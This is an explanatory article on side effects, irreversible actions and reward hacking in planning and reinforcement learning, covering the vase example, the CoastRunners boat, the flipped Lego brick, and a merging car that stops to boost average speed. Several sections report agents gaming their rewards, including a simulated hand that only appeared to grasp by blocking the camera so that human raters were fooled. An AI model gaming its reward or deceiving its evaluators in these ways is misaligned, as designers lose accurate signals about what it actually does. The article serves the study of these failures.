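# Side effects and irreversible actions in planning and robotics

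## How an agent that follows its objective causes unwanted effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal or maximise a reward. Planning programs, game-playing programs, warehouse robots and driverless cars are all agents. A negative side effect is an unwanted effect of an agent's actions in addition to the intended ones. Somebody can often repair the damage afterwards, but some damage comes from an irreversible action, after which the agent can no longer return to the earlier state.

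In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. They also describe a driverless car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. They argue that both machines were doing their jobs, perhaps even optimally given the information they had.

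### Planners and reward maximisers

A symbolic planner represents a situation as a list of facts. Its designer supplies an initial situation, a goal and a set of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes planning as the search for a sequence of those actions that turns the initial situation into one that satisfies the goal. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, a STRIPS action has preconditions, which determine when it applies, an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that become false. For example, pushing a box from cell 3 of a room to cell 4 has the precondition "box in cell 3", adds "box in cell 4" and deletes "box in cell 3". To compute the next state, the planner removes the facts on the delete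 list from the current state and inserts those on the add list. An optimal planner that weights all actions equally returns the shortest sequence that reaches the goal.

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) formally defines a state as complete, so any fact missing from it counts as false, and a goal as partial, so facts missing from it may be true or false. The goal "box at the far wall" is therefore met equally well whether the room is tidy or full of broken china.

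Many other agents, reinforcement learners among them, work with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task as states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that says which action it takes in each state, and it prefers the policy with the highest expected total reward. For the best policy, the value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

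where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. (Designers often multiply the sum by a discount factor slightly below 1; the example below does without one.) A planner of this kind computes V from a model that it already has. A reinforcement learner finds a good policy by trial and error. In both cases rewards and probabilities are all that enter the formula, so damage that changes no reward, now or later, has no influence on the choice.

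### The price of a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the field's standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 50 for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct path, through the vase, takes 6 steps, and the detour takes 8.

- Through the vase: 50 − 6 = 44
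- Around the vase: 50 − 8 = 42

The agent breaks the vase because the direct path scores 44, which is 2 more than the detour. With a penalty p for breaking the vase, the direct path scores 44 − p, so the agent takes the detour whenever p is greater than 2. If p is exactly 2, the agent is indifferent. Raising the delivery reward from 50 to 5,000 wouldn't change the choice, because the agent collects the reward on either path. A symbolic planner with equal action costs also breaks the vase, because the direct plan has 6 actions and the detour has 8.

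A very small penalty for breaking the vase would have saved it, but the designer was thinking about the box and didn't include one. Amodei and colleagues say that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task, such as the two steps saved here.

Amodei and colleagues accept that a designer who is already worried about vases can add a penalty for breaking them. But they point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such disruption in advance. They think the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Because no one has a list of those constraints, researchers later tried a general impact penalty, which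 grows with how far the agent has changed its surroundings, instead of a separate penalty for each kind of damage.

The 2016 paper argues that very different tasks can have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. This is a reason not to leave side effects entirely to the designer of each task's objective. The paper also argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have often arranged a room to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. But it grants that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

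### Reward hacking, and where it overlaps

In the vase example, the box arrives as the designer intended. Reward hacking is a different failure. It can occur when the proxy reward, which is the reward the designer wrote down, differs from the true reward, which is what the designer wanted. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high proxy reward in a way that fails the designer's intention. For example, Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes. The robot can get a perfect proxy reward by closing its eyes, which leaves the office as dirty as before.

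An agent hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task as its designer meant it. It causes a negative side effect when it damages something outside the task. A single behaviour can do both, and the same paper contains a good candidate. A designer notices that a robot which cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards it for the bleach it uses. The robot pours the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues offer this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they do not discuss it as a side effect. The behaviour is a hack because the floor is still dirty, but the bleach in the sewer is also a side effect by any ordinary standard.

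The 2016 paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. It sorts them by where the design went wrong, and groups side effects with reward hacking because in both the designer specified the wrong objective function. The harm would follow even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the vase example, better training only makes the agent more reliable at finding the path worth 44.

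Saisubramanian and colleagues doubt that the objective is always to blame. Driverless cars in Boston, programmed to avoid obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The researchers argue that the objective was sound. The cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds, and engineers later added it. This is a slightly awkward example of a side effect, because the main problem was that the cars made no progress. Still, an agent with a reasonable objective can do damage because its model of the world leaves out too much.

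There are, then, at least two places to look for the fault, and constraints make a third.

If the agent's model represents the vase and its breaking but the reward has no term for the breaking, the cause is a badly designed reward. Adding that term fixes the problem.

An incomplete model lacks features, effects or preferences that matter. If the robot's state doesn't record whether the vase is broken, the designer can't penalize breaking it, and two rooms that differ only in whether the vase is broken are the same state to the agent.

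A constraint is a condition that the agent's plan or policy must satisfy, however much reward the agent would gain by violating it. A penalty only reduces the agent's reward for breaking the vase. If the penalty is 3 and the detour is lengthened to 10 steps, the agent breaks the vase again, because 44 − 3 = 41 is more than 50 − 10 = 40. A constraint against breaking the vase would hold however long the detour was, and a planner can check it while building the plan. But a constraint can also be weak if it covers vases and not lamps, or if it limits only the average number of breakages over many runs, which allows a breakage in any particular run.

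### Why no model lists everything

Research on planning found three obstacles to designers preventing unwanted effects by writing better models, long before AI safety researchers began studying side effects.

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969, is the problem of stating in logic what an action does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules do not imply that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add an axiom for each property that an action does not change. A domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms, so one with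 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000.

Planners get around this by assuming that whatever is not on an action's add or delete list does not change, as lecture slides from Michigan Tech explain for STRIPS-style planners. According to the encyclopedia, researchers have more or less solved the technical problem with methods of this sort. But the assumption can make a planner miss side effects. If the designer forgets to put "vase intact" on the push action's delete list, the planner predicts with certainty that the vase will stay intact.

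The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence* (Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams, 1993) gives the example of everything that could prevent an aircraft from taking off. The Michigan Tech slides give a simpler example, in which a robot can pick up a block only if the block is not glued or nailed to the table, among other conditions. When an unlisted precondition fails, the action does something other than what the model predicts.

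The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who walks into a room also brings a shirt along, and a complete model would have to record where the shirt went. Similarly, when the robot pushes the box and the box tips the vase, the tipped vase and the spilled water are indirect effects of the push.

Lee and colleagues thought the qualification and ramification problems were less troublesome in practice than they look, because solving a problem usually requires only the knowledge that bears on it. For example, ground engineers who want to know what is keeping an aircraft from taking off do not have to consider the weather. This seems right for completing a task, but it does not help with side effects, because an agent can, by definition, succeed at its task with a model that omits them. In a footnote, Amodei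 and colleagues wrote that they suspected a connection between side effects and the frame problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues list the qualification and ramification problems among the practical reasons why agents reason with models that lack relevant details. They add that training in a simulator does not avoid this, because the people who build simulators also leave details out.

### Seven properties of side effects

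The appropriate remedy depends on the kind of side effect the agent causes. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish seven properties of side effects. The examples below are theirs, although they use the gulls example in a different context.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing pedestrians is significant; failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
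| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting covers marks on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs as it pushes a box does so often where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall in only 20% of its slips |
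| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot observes the scratch it made but has no information that scratches are bad |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Gulls on the road stop the car altogether; splashing pedestrians does not delay it |

Several of these properties affect the vase example. If the vase falls only one time in five, the expected penalty is 0.2p, so the designer needs a p above 10, rather than above 2, to make the agent take the detour. If there is no detour, the damage is unavoidable, and someone has to decide whether the delivery is worth breaking the vase. Exclusivity affects how soon anyone notices a side effect. A side effect that blocks the task shows up as a failed task, but if it leaves the task untouched, the three researchers observe that it is typically hard to identify at design time.

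Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect reversible if anyone, whether the agent or someone else, can undo it. Whether an action is irreversible, as defined at the start, depends only on what the agent can undo. In planning, an action is irreversible if it deletes a fact that no later sequence of the agent's own actions can restore. If a robot marks a wall that it cannot repaint but a person can, its action is irreversible and the side effect is reversible. Irreversible actions are not always bad. A kitchen robot has to crack eggs to make an omelette, even though it cannot undo the cracking.

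## The racing boat and the block-stacking arm: reward earned without the task

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race motorboats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learner trained with this score as its reward. The boat went round in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing its laps to knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

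OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The score was a proxy for the true reward, a good race. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. An agent that exploits a loophole has passed the test if researchers only want to know how well an algorithm maximises a given reward, but it has failed if they want a boat that races.

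The fires and crashes are a separate fault, and would have been negative side effects even if the boat had won. OpenAI mentions no penalty for them in the score, just as the box-moving robot had no penalty for breaking the vase.

### How long an episode must be before circling wins

The boat can either collect a fixed sum once by finishing the race or collect a small sum repeatedly by circling the lagoon. Let G be the total points for finishing, including any targets on the way, and let q be the points for one lap of the lagoon. A lap takes L seconds, the lagoon is d seconds from the start, and the episode lasts T seconds.

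- Finishing: G
- Circling: q × (the number of whole laps that fit into T − d seconds)

Circling wins once the number of laps exceeds G/q. Ignoring the rounding to whole laps, that happens when

T > d + L · G/q

OpenAI's post doesn't give the points per target, so the following figures are invented. Suppose finishing is worth 1,000 points, the lagoon is 10 seconds away, and each lap there takes 5 seconds and earns 30 points. The boat passes 1,000 points on its 34th lap, which brings it to 1,020. That lap ends at 10 + 34 × 5 = 180 seconds, so circling earns more than finishing in any episode of 3 minutes or more.

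Doubling the sum for finishing moves the threshold to 67 laps, or 345 seconds. Unlike the larger delivery reward in the vase example, a larger reward for finishing does help, but for any fixed sum there is an episode long enough for circling to win. (An agent with good enough timing would do both, circling until the last moment and then finishing just before the episode ended. That would hardly be a better race.)

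With a discount factor below 1, an endless series of laps has a finite value. At 0.99 per second, circling forever is worth about 526 points at the start of the race. But the discount also shrinks the reward for finishing. If the boat needs 100 seconds to reach the line, the 1,000 points for finishing are worth only about 366 at the start, so the agent still circles. The reward would have to exceed about 1,440 points for the agent to prefer finishing.

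Clark and Amodei suggest other remedies. The agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to complete the course. People could also rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They warn that this kind of inference can also go wrong. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even when the stakes are much higher. The post doesn't report testing any of these remedies on CoastRunners.

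### The arm that turned the brick over

The boat's targets were built into the game. In robotics, designers often add such intermediate rewards themselves, which is called reward shaping, because a robot rewarded only for finishing the task may never complete it by chance.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had this difficulty with a simulated robot arm at DeepMind. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward for stacking alone, it learned nothing. The researchers therefore tried rewards for the stages of the task:

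| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingers are in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1.00 |

In describing the condition for grasping, the researchers state their assumption that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it. In one version of the reward, however, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns over. The arm flipped the brick and received the grasping reward without grasping anything.

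Their post gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of that face. Krakovna corrected this when a reader of *Specification gaming* asked why the arm didn't put the upturned brick on top of the other one, where its bottom face would have been higher still. She replied that the arm received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up. The extra height would have earned no more reward, and flipping the brick where it lay was easier.

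The obvious fix is to measure from the right point, though Popov and colleagues don't describe the change they made. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a successful stack should also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

Popov and colleagues report another failure, in which the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The arithmetic resembles the boat's. Successful policies earned more than 100 in an episode of 150 steps, so the arm must have collected these rewards at every step, not once per stage. Suppose 20 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 20 × 0.25 = 5. If setting it down takes 4 steps without reward, a successful stack earns 16 × 1 = 16. If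 a failed attempt earns nothing, an attempt earns 16p on average, where p is the chance of success. The arm therefore does better to keep holding unless p is above 5/16, or about 31 percent. An arm that is still learning will be below that, and if it never tries to stack, it won't get better at stacking.

Popov and colleagues overcame these failures in two ways. They added rewards that grew smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second, and the arm learned the whole task. They also tried starting the arm at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. The plain reward for stacking was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. This second method avoids the risk of badly designed intermediate rewards, but it requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the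 task. The final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions.

### The hand in front of the camera

A designer who doesn't trust a handwritten formula can have the agent learn its reward from people's judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published such a method in 2017. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that it assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

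P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For example, predicted reward totals of 2 and 1 for two clips give a probability of about 73 percent that the person chooses the first. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learner tries to maximise the predicted reward, and new clips of its behaviour go back to the person for comparison.

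The method works well on tasks that are easy to judge and hard to specify. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

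The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, a ball in the published animation. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward was the model's prediction of what a person would prefer, not a height condition written by a designer, and the person saw a flat picture in which a hand in front of a ball looked much like a hand around it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post says that this addressed "this particular problem", which is fair, because the lines would not help people detect a grasp that looks firm but is loose.

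A reward model can also fail when nobody has misjudged a clip. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes agents trained in the same way on video games. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent later reached situations that no one had judged, and the model sometimes predicted too high a reward for them. In one game the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely, because the predicted reward for this was higher than for winning or losing the point. Like the boat, the agent repeated the same behavior to collect reward, but the cause was an error in the reward model rather than reappearing targets. People can correct such errors by continuing to judge new clips, if they notice the errors.

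### Helper rewards that cannot pay for a loop

Designers had met the loop problem long before CoastRunners. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

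The bicycle earns reward as it approaches the goal on one half of each circle and loses nothing as it moves away on the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns as much as 60 metres of real progress.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 in total. Going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. After 107 trips forward and back, the agent has earned more than that, and if nothing ends the episode, it can keep increasing its reward without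 ever reaching the goal.

The repair is to charge for a move away exactly what the designer pays for the move towards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that the slides explain, put this in a general form. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be the progress made so far. The helper reward F for moving from state s to state s′ is then

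F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives the original reward R plus F.

With γ = 1, F is simply the change in potential. Suppose the agent passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃ and returns to s₁. The helper rewards add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The potentials cancel in the same way around a cycle of any length, so no loop can produce a net gain from helper rewards of this form. In the example with four positions, Klassen sets the potentials at 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A trip forward and back therefore totals −2, the same as without the helper reward. For the bicycle, the designer can use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. The bicycle then earns 60 on one half of the 30-metre circle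 and loses 60 on the other.

With γ below 1, the helper rewards around a single loop need not cancel exactly. But if the potentials are bounded, the discounted sum of the helper rewards over an endless run is −Φ(s), where s is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so this sum doesn't affect its choices.

The full theorem covers every policy, looping or not. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. When Ng, Harada and Russell's helper reward is added, this value becomes

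Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The new reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the original. With γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop, and that this state has potential 0. The three authors also showed that, apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any addition of another form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

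*Policy invariance under reward transformations* allows any potential, but a good one makes learning faster. The ideal potential is V, the value of each state under the original reward, which the designer doesn't know in advance and has to estimate. In one of the test problems, an agent on a grid receives a reward of -1 per step, and its moves succeed 80 percent of the time. The estimate for each square was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

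### An optimal policy for the wrong reward

The theorem says that adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy of the original reward unchanged, whether or not that reward was right. If the designer of the box-moving robot adds a potential-based reward for getting closer to the far wall, the path through the vase still earns 2 more than the detour.

Whether shaping explains the boat's circling depends on which reward counts as the original. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based and so changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. This makes sense if the original reward is for finishing the race. But by OpenAI's account, the targets were how the game kept score. If that score is the original reward, circling already beats finishing, and no potential-based addition can reverse the order. The designer would have to replace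 the score with a reward for finishing and then, if the boat learned too slowly, add a shaping reward with a potential based on progress along the course, which would give no net reward for a lap of the lagoon.

The theorem would have been more useful for the arm, where the stacking reward was sound and the helper rewards caused the problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares the two kinds of shaping on a robot locomotion task, explains that direct shaping rewards being in a good state, while potential-based shaping rewards an improvement. With γ = 1, a potential of 0.25 for a raised brick would give the arm 0.25 once, when the brick went up, and take it back when the brick came down. Holding the brick for 20 steps would earn no more than holding it for one. Even with the wrong reference point, flipping the brick would never earn more than 0.25 in total, while a completed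 stack earns 1 per step. The mistake could still slow learning, but it would no longer make flipping the better policy.

Potential-based shaping could not have helped with the hand. The agent's only reward was the learned one, and if that reward was higher for a grasp that only looked successful than for a visible failure, it would remain higher after any potential-based term was added.

A potential-based reward also requires something to measure the state that the potential depends on. Popov and colleagues note that finding the positions of real Lego bricks would take extra instruments. In a 2004 experiment, researchers rewarded a small Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path that they wanted it to follow. The robot could only go forward, left or right, but it alternated combinations of these actions to zigzag slowly backwards, and drove the first straight stretch over and over.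 Rewarding its position along the path was not feasible with its sensors, so the researchers added a reward for the forward action instead.

### Rewards from other models

Recent work often uses models instead of people to write or judge the reward. *RoboReward* (2026) evaluates 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, as reward functions for many tasks and types of robot. The aim is to replace the human supervision or handmade rewards that reinforcement learning on real robots has depended on, since both are hard to extend to new tasks. Other systems have a language model write the reward function as program code. *RHyVE* (2026) treats such a function as a hypothesis to verify before the robot learns from it. These methods may well prevent an error like the wrong reference point, but a model that judges a grasp from camera images could make the same mistake as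 the people who watched the hand.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) puts the safeguard in the learning process. The method simulates what each candidate policy would do and scores the results with an evaluator that stays fixed during the comparison. This comparison limits what the agent learns, so a policy that would earn more reward by hacking should be rejected if the evaluator gives it a low score.

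To simulate a policy, the method needs a model of how the world responds to actions. One experiment tested whether a rough model would be enough, using a simulated task called Box Moving. The researchers trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 units each, on only 50 episodes of random behaviour to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. They then froze the network and used it in place of the real environment for the comparisons. The agent still avoided reward hacking and matched the Oracle, the paper's reference agent, as it had with the real environment.

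Encouragingly, the predictions apparently needn't be very accurate. But Box Moving is much simpler than controlling nine joints, and the method depends on an evaluator that already ranks hacking below honest behaviour. An evaluator that judged the hand in front of the camera from the same pictures would have ranked the false grasp as highly as a real one and allowed it.

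## The traffic controller: what happens as an agent gets better at the wrong reward

In the vase example, better training only makes the agent break the vase more reliably. But an agent can also be too weak to find the harmful policy, so the damage appears only once the agent improves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by training agents of different capability on the same wrong proxy.

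They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to a pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for them, each wrong in one of three ways. A proxy can include the right considerations but weigh them wrongly, for example by penalising lane changes too little. It can replace the right quantity with a similar one, for example by using average speed instead of average commute time. Or it can measure the right quantity over too small an area, such as only the road near a junction.

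The researchers varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its neural network, its training time, the resolution of its actions (how finely it could set a car's acceleration, for instance) and the noise in its observations.

### Stopping at the merge

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls a merging car, and a model of human drivers controls the cars around it. The agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars and sets its car's acceleration. The true reward penalises long average commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed.

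Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car before it joined the highway. The other cars no longer had to slow down for it, so the average speed rose. But the stopped car never got anywhere, so the average commute became longer.

An invented example shows how both averages can rise at once. Suppose ten cars have to travel 1 kilometre. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the tenth stands still until the simulation ends at 300 seconds.

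- Average speed: 20 if it merges, (9 × 25 + 0) / 10 = 22.5 if it stops
- Average commute: 50 seconds if it merges, (9 × 40 + 300) / 10 = 66 seconds if it stops

The proxy includes the stranded car's speed, but that speed can't fall below zero, while the car's commute gets longer with every second it waits. Stopping the car raises the proxy once the other nine cars go about 11 percent faster. With 99 other cars, a gain of about 1 percent would be enough.

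*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the agent exploits a bug or omission in its environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The merge is a case of flawed reward, because standing still is an ordinary thing for a car to do and the simulator computed its consequences correctly. To fix it, the designer has to change what the agent is rewarded for.

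### Sudden drops and how to notice them

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. They also found that in some tasks the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition.

The merge suggests why the change can be sudden. A car that creeps onto the highway at half speed holds everyone up and presumably scores badly on both rewards, so the agent has little to gain from any behavior between merging well and not merging at all. A designer who tests only small networks may see both rewards rise together and expect a larger network to do even better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes the resulting curve, in which both rewards rise at first,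 then the true reward collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Optimising a wrong proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues counted it in five of the nine settings. Pan and his co-authors made the proxies faulty on purpose, so this fraction isn't an estimate of how often rewards go wrong when designers are trying to get them right.

Since a designer can't count on a gradual warning, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also proposed a detection task. The task is to determine whether an unknown policy is aberrant, given a trusted policy whose behaviour people have accepted. Their baseline detectors measured how far the two policies' action probabilities differed. No detector was best on every task, so the researchers offered them as a starting point for better ones.

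*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later returned to the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and gave a reason to doubt comparisons of actions alone. It reports that in the glucose task, a policy can keep its action probabilities close to those of an ordinary base policy and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because small differences in each dose can add up. Comparing how often the policies reach each state and take each action there revealed the hacking better than comparing action probabilities alone.

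The same paper found that in every task the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but that optimising the proxy still produced reward hacking. In the merge example, faster cars mean shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, so a designer who compared the two figures would find nothing wrong. The correlation fails in situations that only the optimised agent creates.

### When are two rewards hackable?

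Skalse and colleagues give an exact definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and unhackable if no change does this. A change that leaves either reward the same doesn't make them hackable.

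The table compares three policies for the merging car, again with invented values. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time in seconds. Besides average speed, the table includes a second proxy, a bonus of 1 for a smooth merge.

| Policy | Average speed | Merge bonus | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge hesitantly | 16 | 0 | −62.5 |
| Merge smoothly | 20 | 1 | −50 |
| Stop | 22.5 | 0 | −66 |

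Going from a hesitant merge to a smooth one raises both average speed and the true reward. Going from a smooth merge to stopping raises average speed by 2.5 but lowers the true reward by 16, so these two rewards are hackable. They would be unhackable if the set of policies did not include stopping. An agent too weak to discover stopping can therefore train on average speed without harm, but this becomes dangerous once the agent improves enough to discover it.

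The merge bonus does better. It is unhackable with the true reward on these three policies, because it ranks the smooth merge first and treats the other two as equal. But suppose the agent may also choose at random between policies at the start of each run:

- Stop half the time, merge smoothly half the time: bonus 0.5, true reward −58
- Merge hesitantly 60 percent of the time, smoothly 40 percent: bonus 0.4, true reward −57.5

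Switching from the second mixture to the first raises the bonus but lowers the true reward, so the bonus is now hackable too, even though no one has added a new manoeuvre.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. For the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that ranks policies the same way as the true reward is as good as the true reward but presumably as hard to write, and a proxy that values every policy equally gives the agent nothing to learn from. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so small changes to those frequencies will reveal any difference in how the two functions weight them.

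Considering only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because the theorem covers both sets. For a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two policies in the set behave differently. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite MDP qualifies. Some infinite sets also allow such a proxy and others don't, and the researchers leave the full classification open.

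A designer may know that an unhackable proxy exists without knowing how to find it. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Since both proxies omit something the owner values, the designer has to compare the rewards for different combinations of rooms to tell which proxy is hackable.

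The definition is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if no learner would ever find the only offending policy, so hackability doesn't guarantee that an agent will hack. It also doesn't measure the damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work often measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, which doesn't separate a disappointing agent from a harmful one. They set the threshold for harm at the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. If the average commute without the controlled car were 55 seconds, stopping the car and merging hesitantly would both count as harmful.

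A small error in the reward can still lead to bad results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal and a large one for reaching the final goal. If the agent goes a long time without reward after each visit to the final goal, it can get a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever. The arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it did so for a similar reason.

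### How optimisation uses up what the reward leaves out

Features that a reward omits, such as the condition of a vase, often get worse, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes this to limited resources. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, but the robot's proxy reward includes only some of them. Because the features compete for resources, the robot can eventually raise the included ones only by lowering the others.

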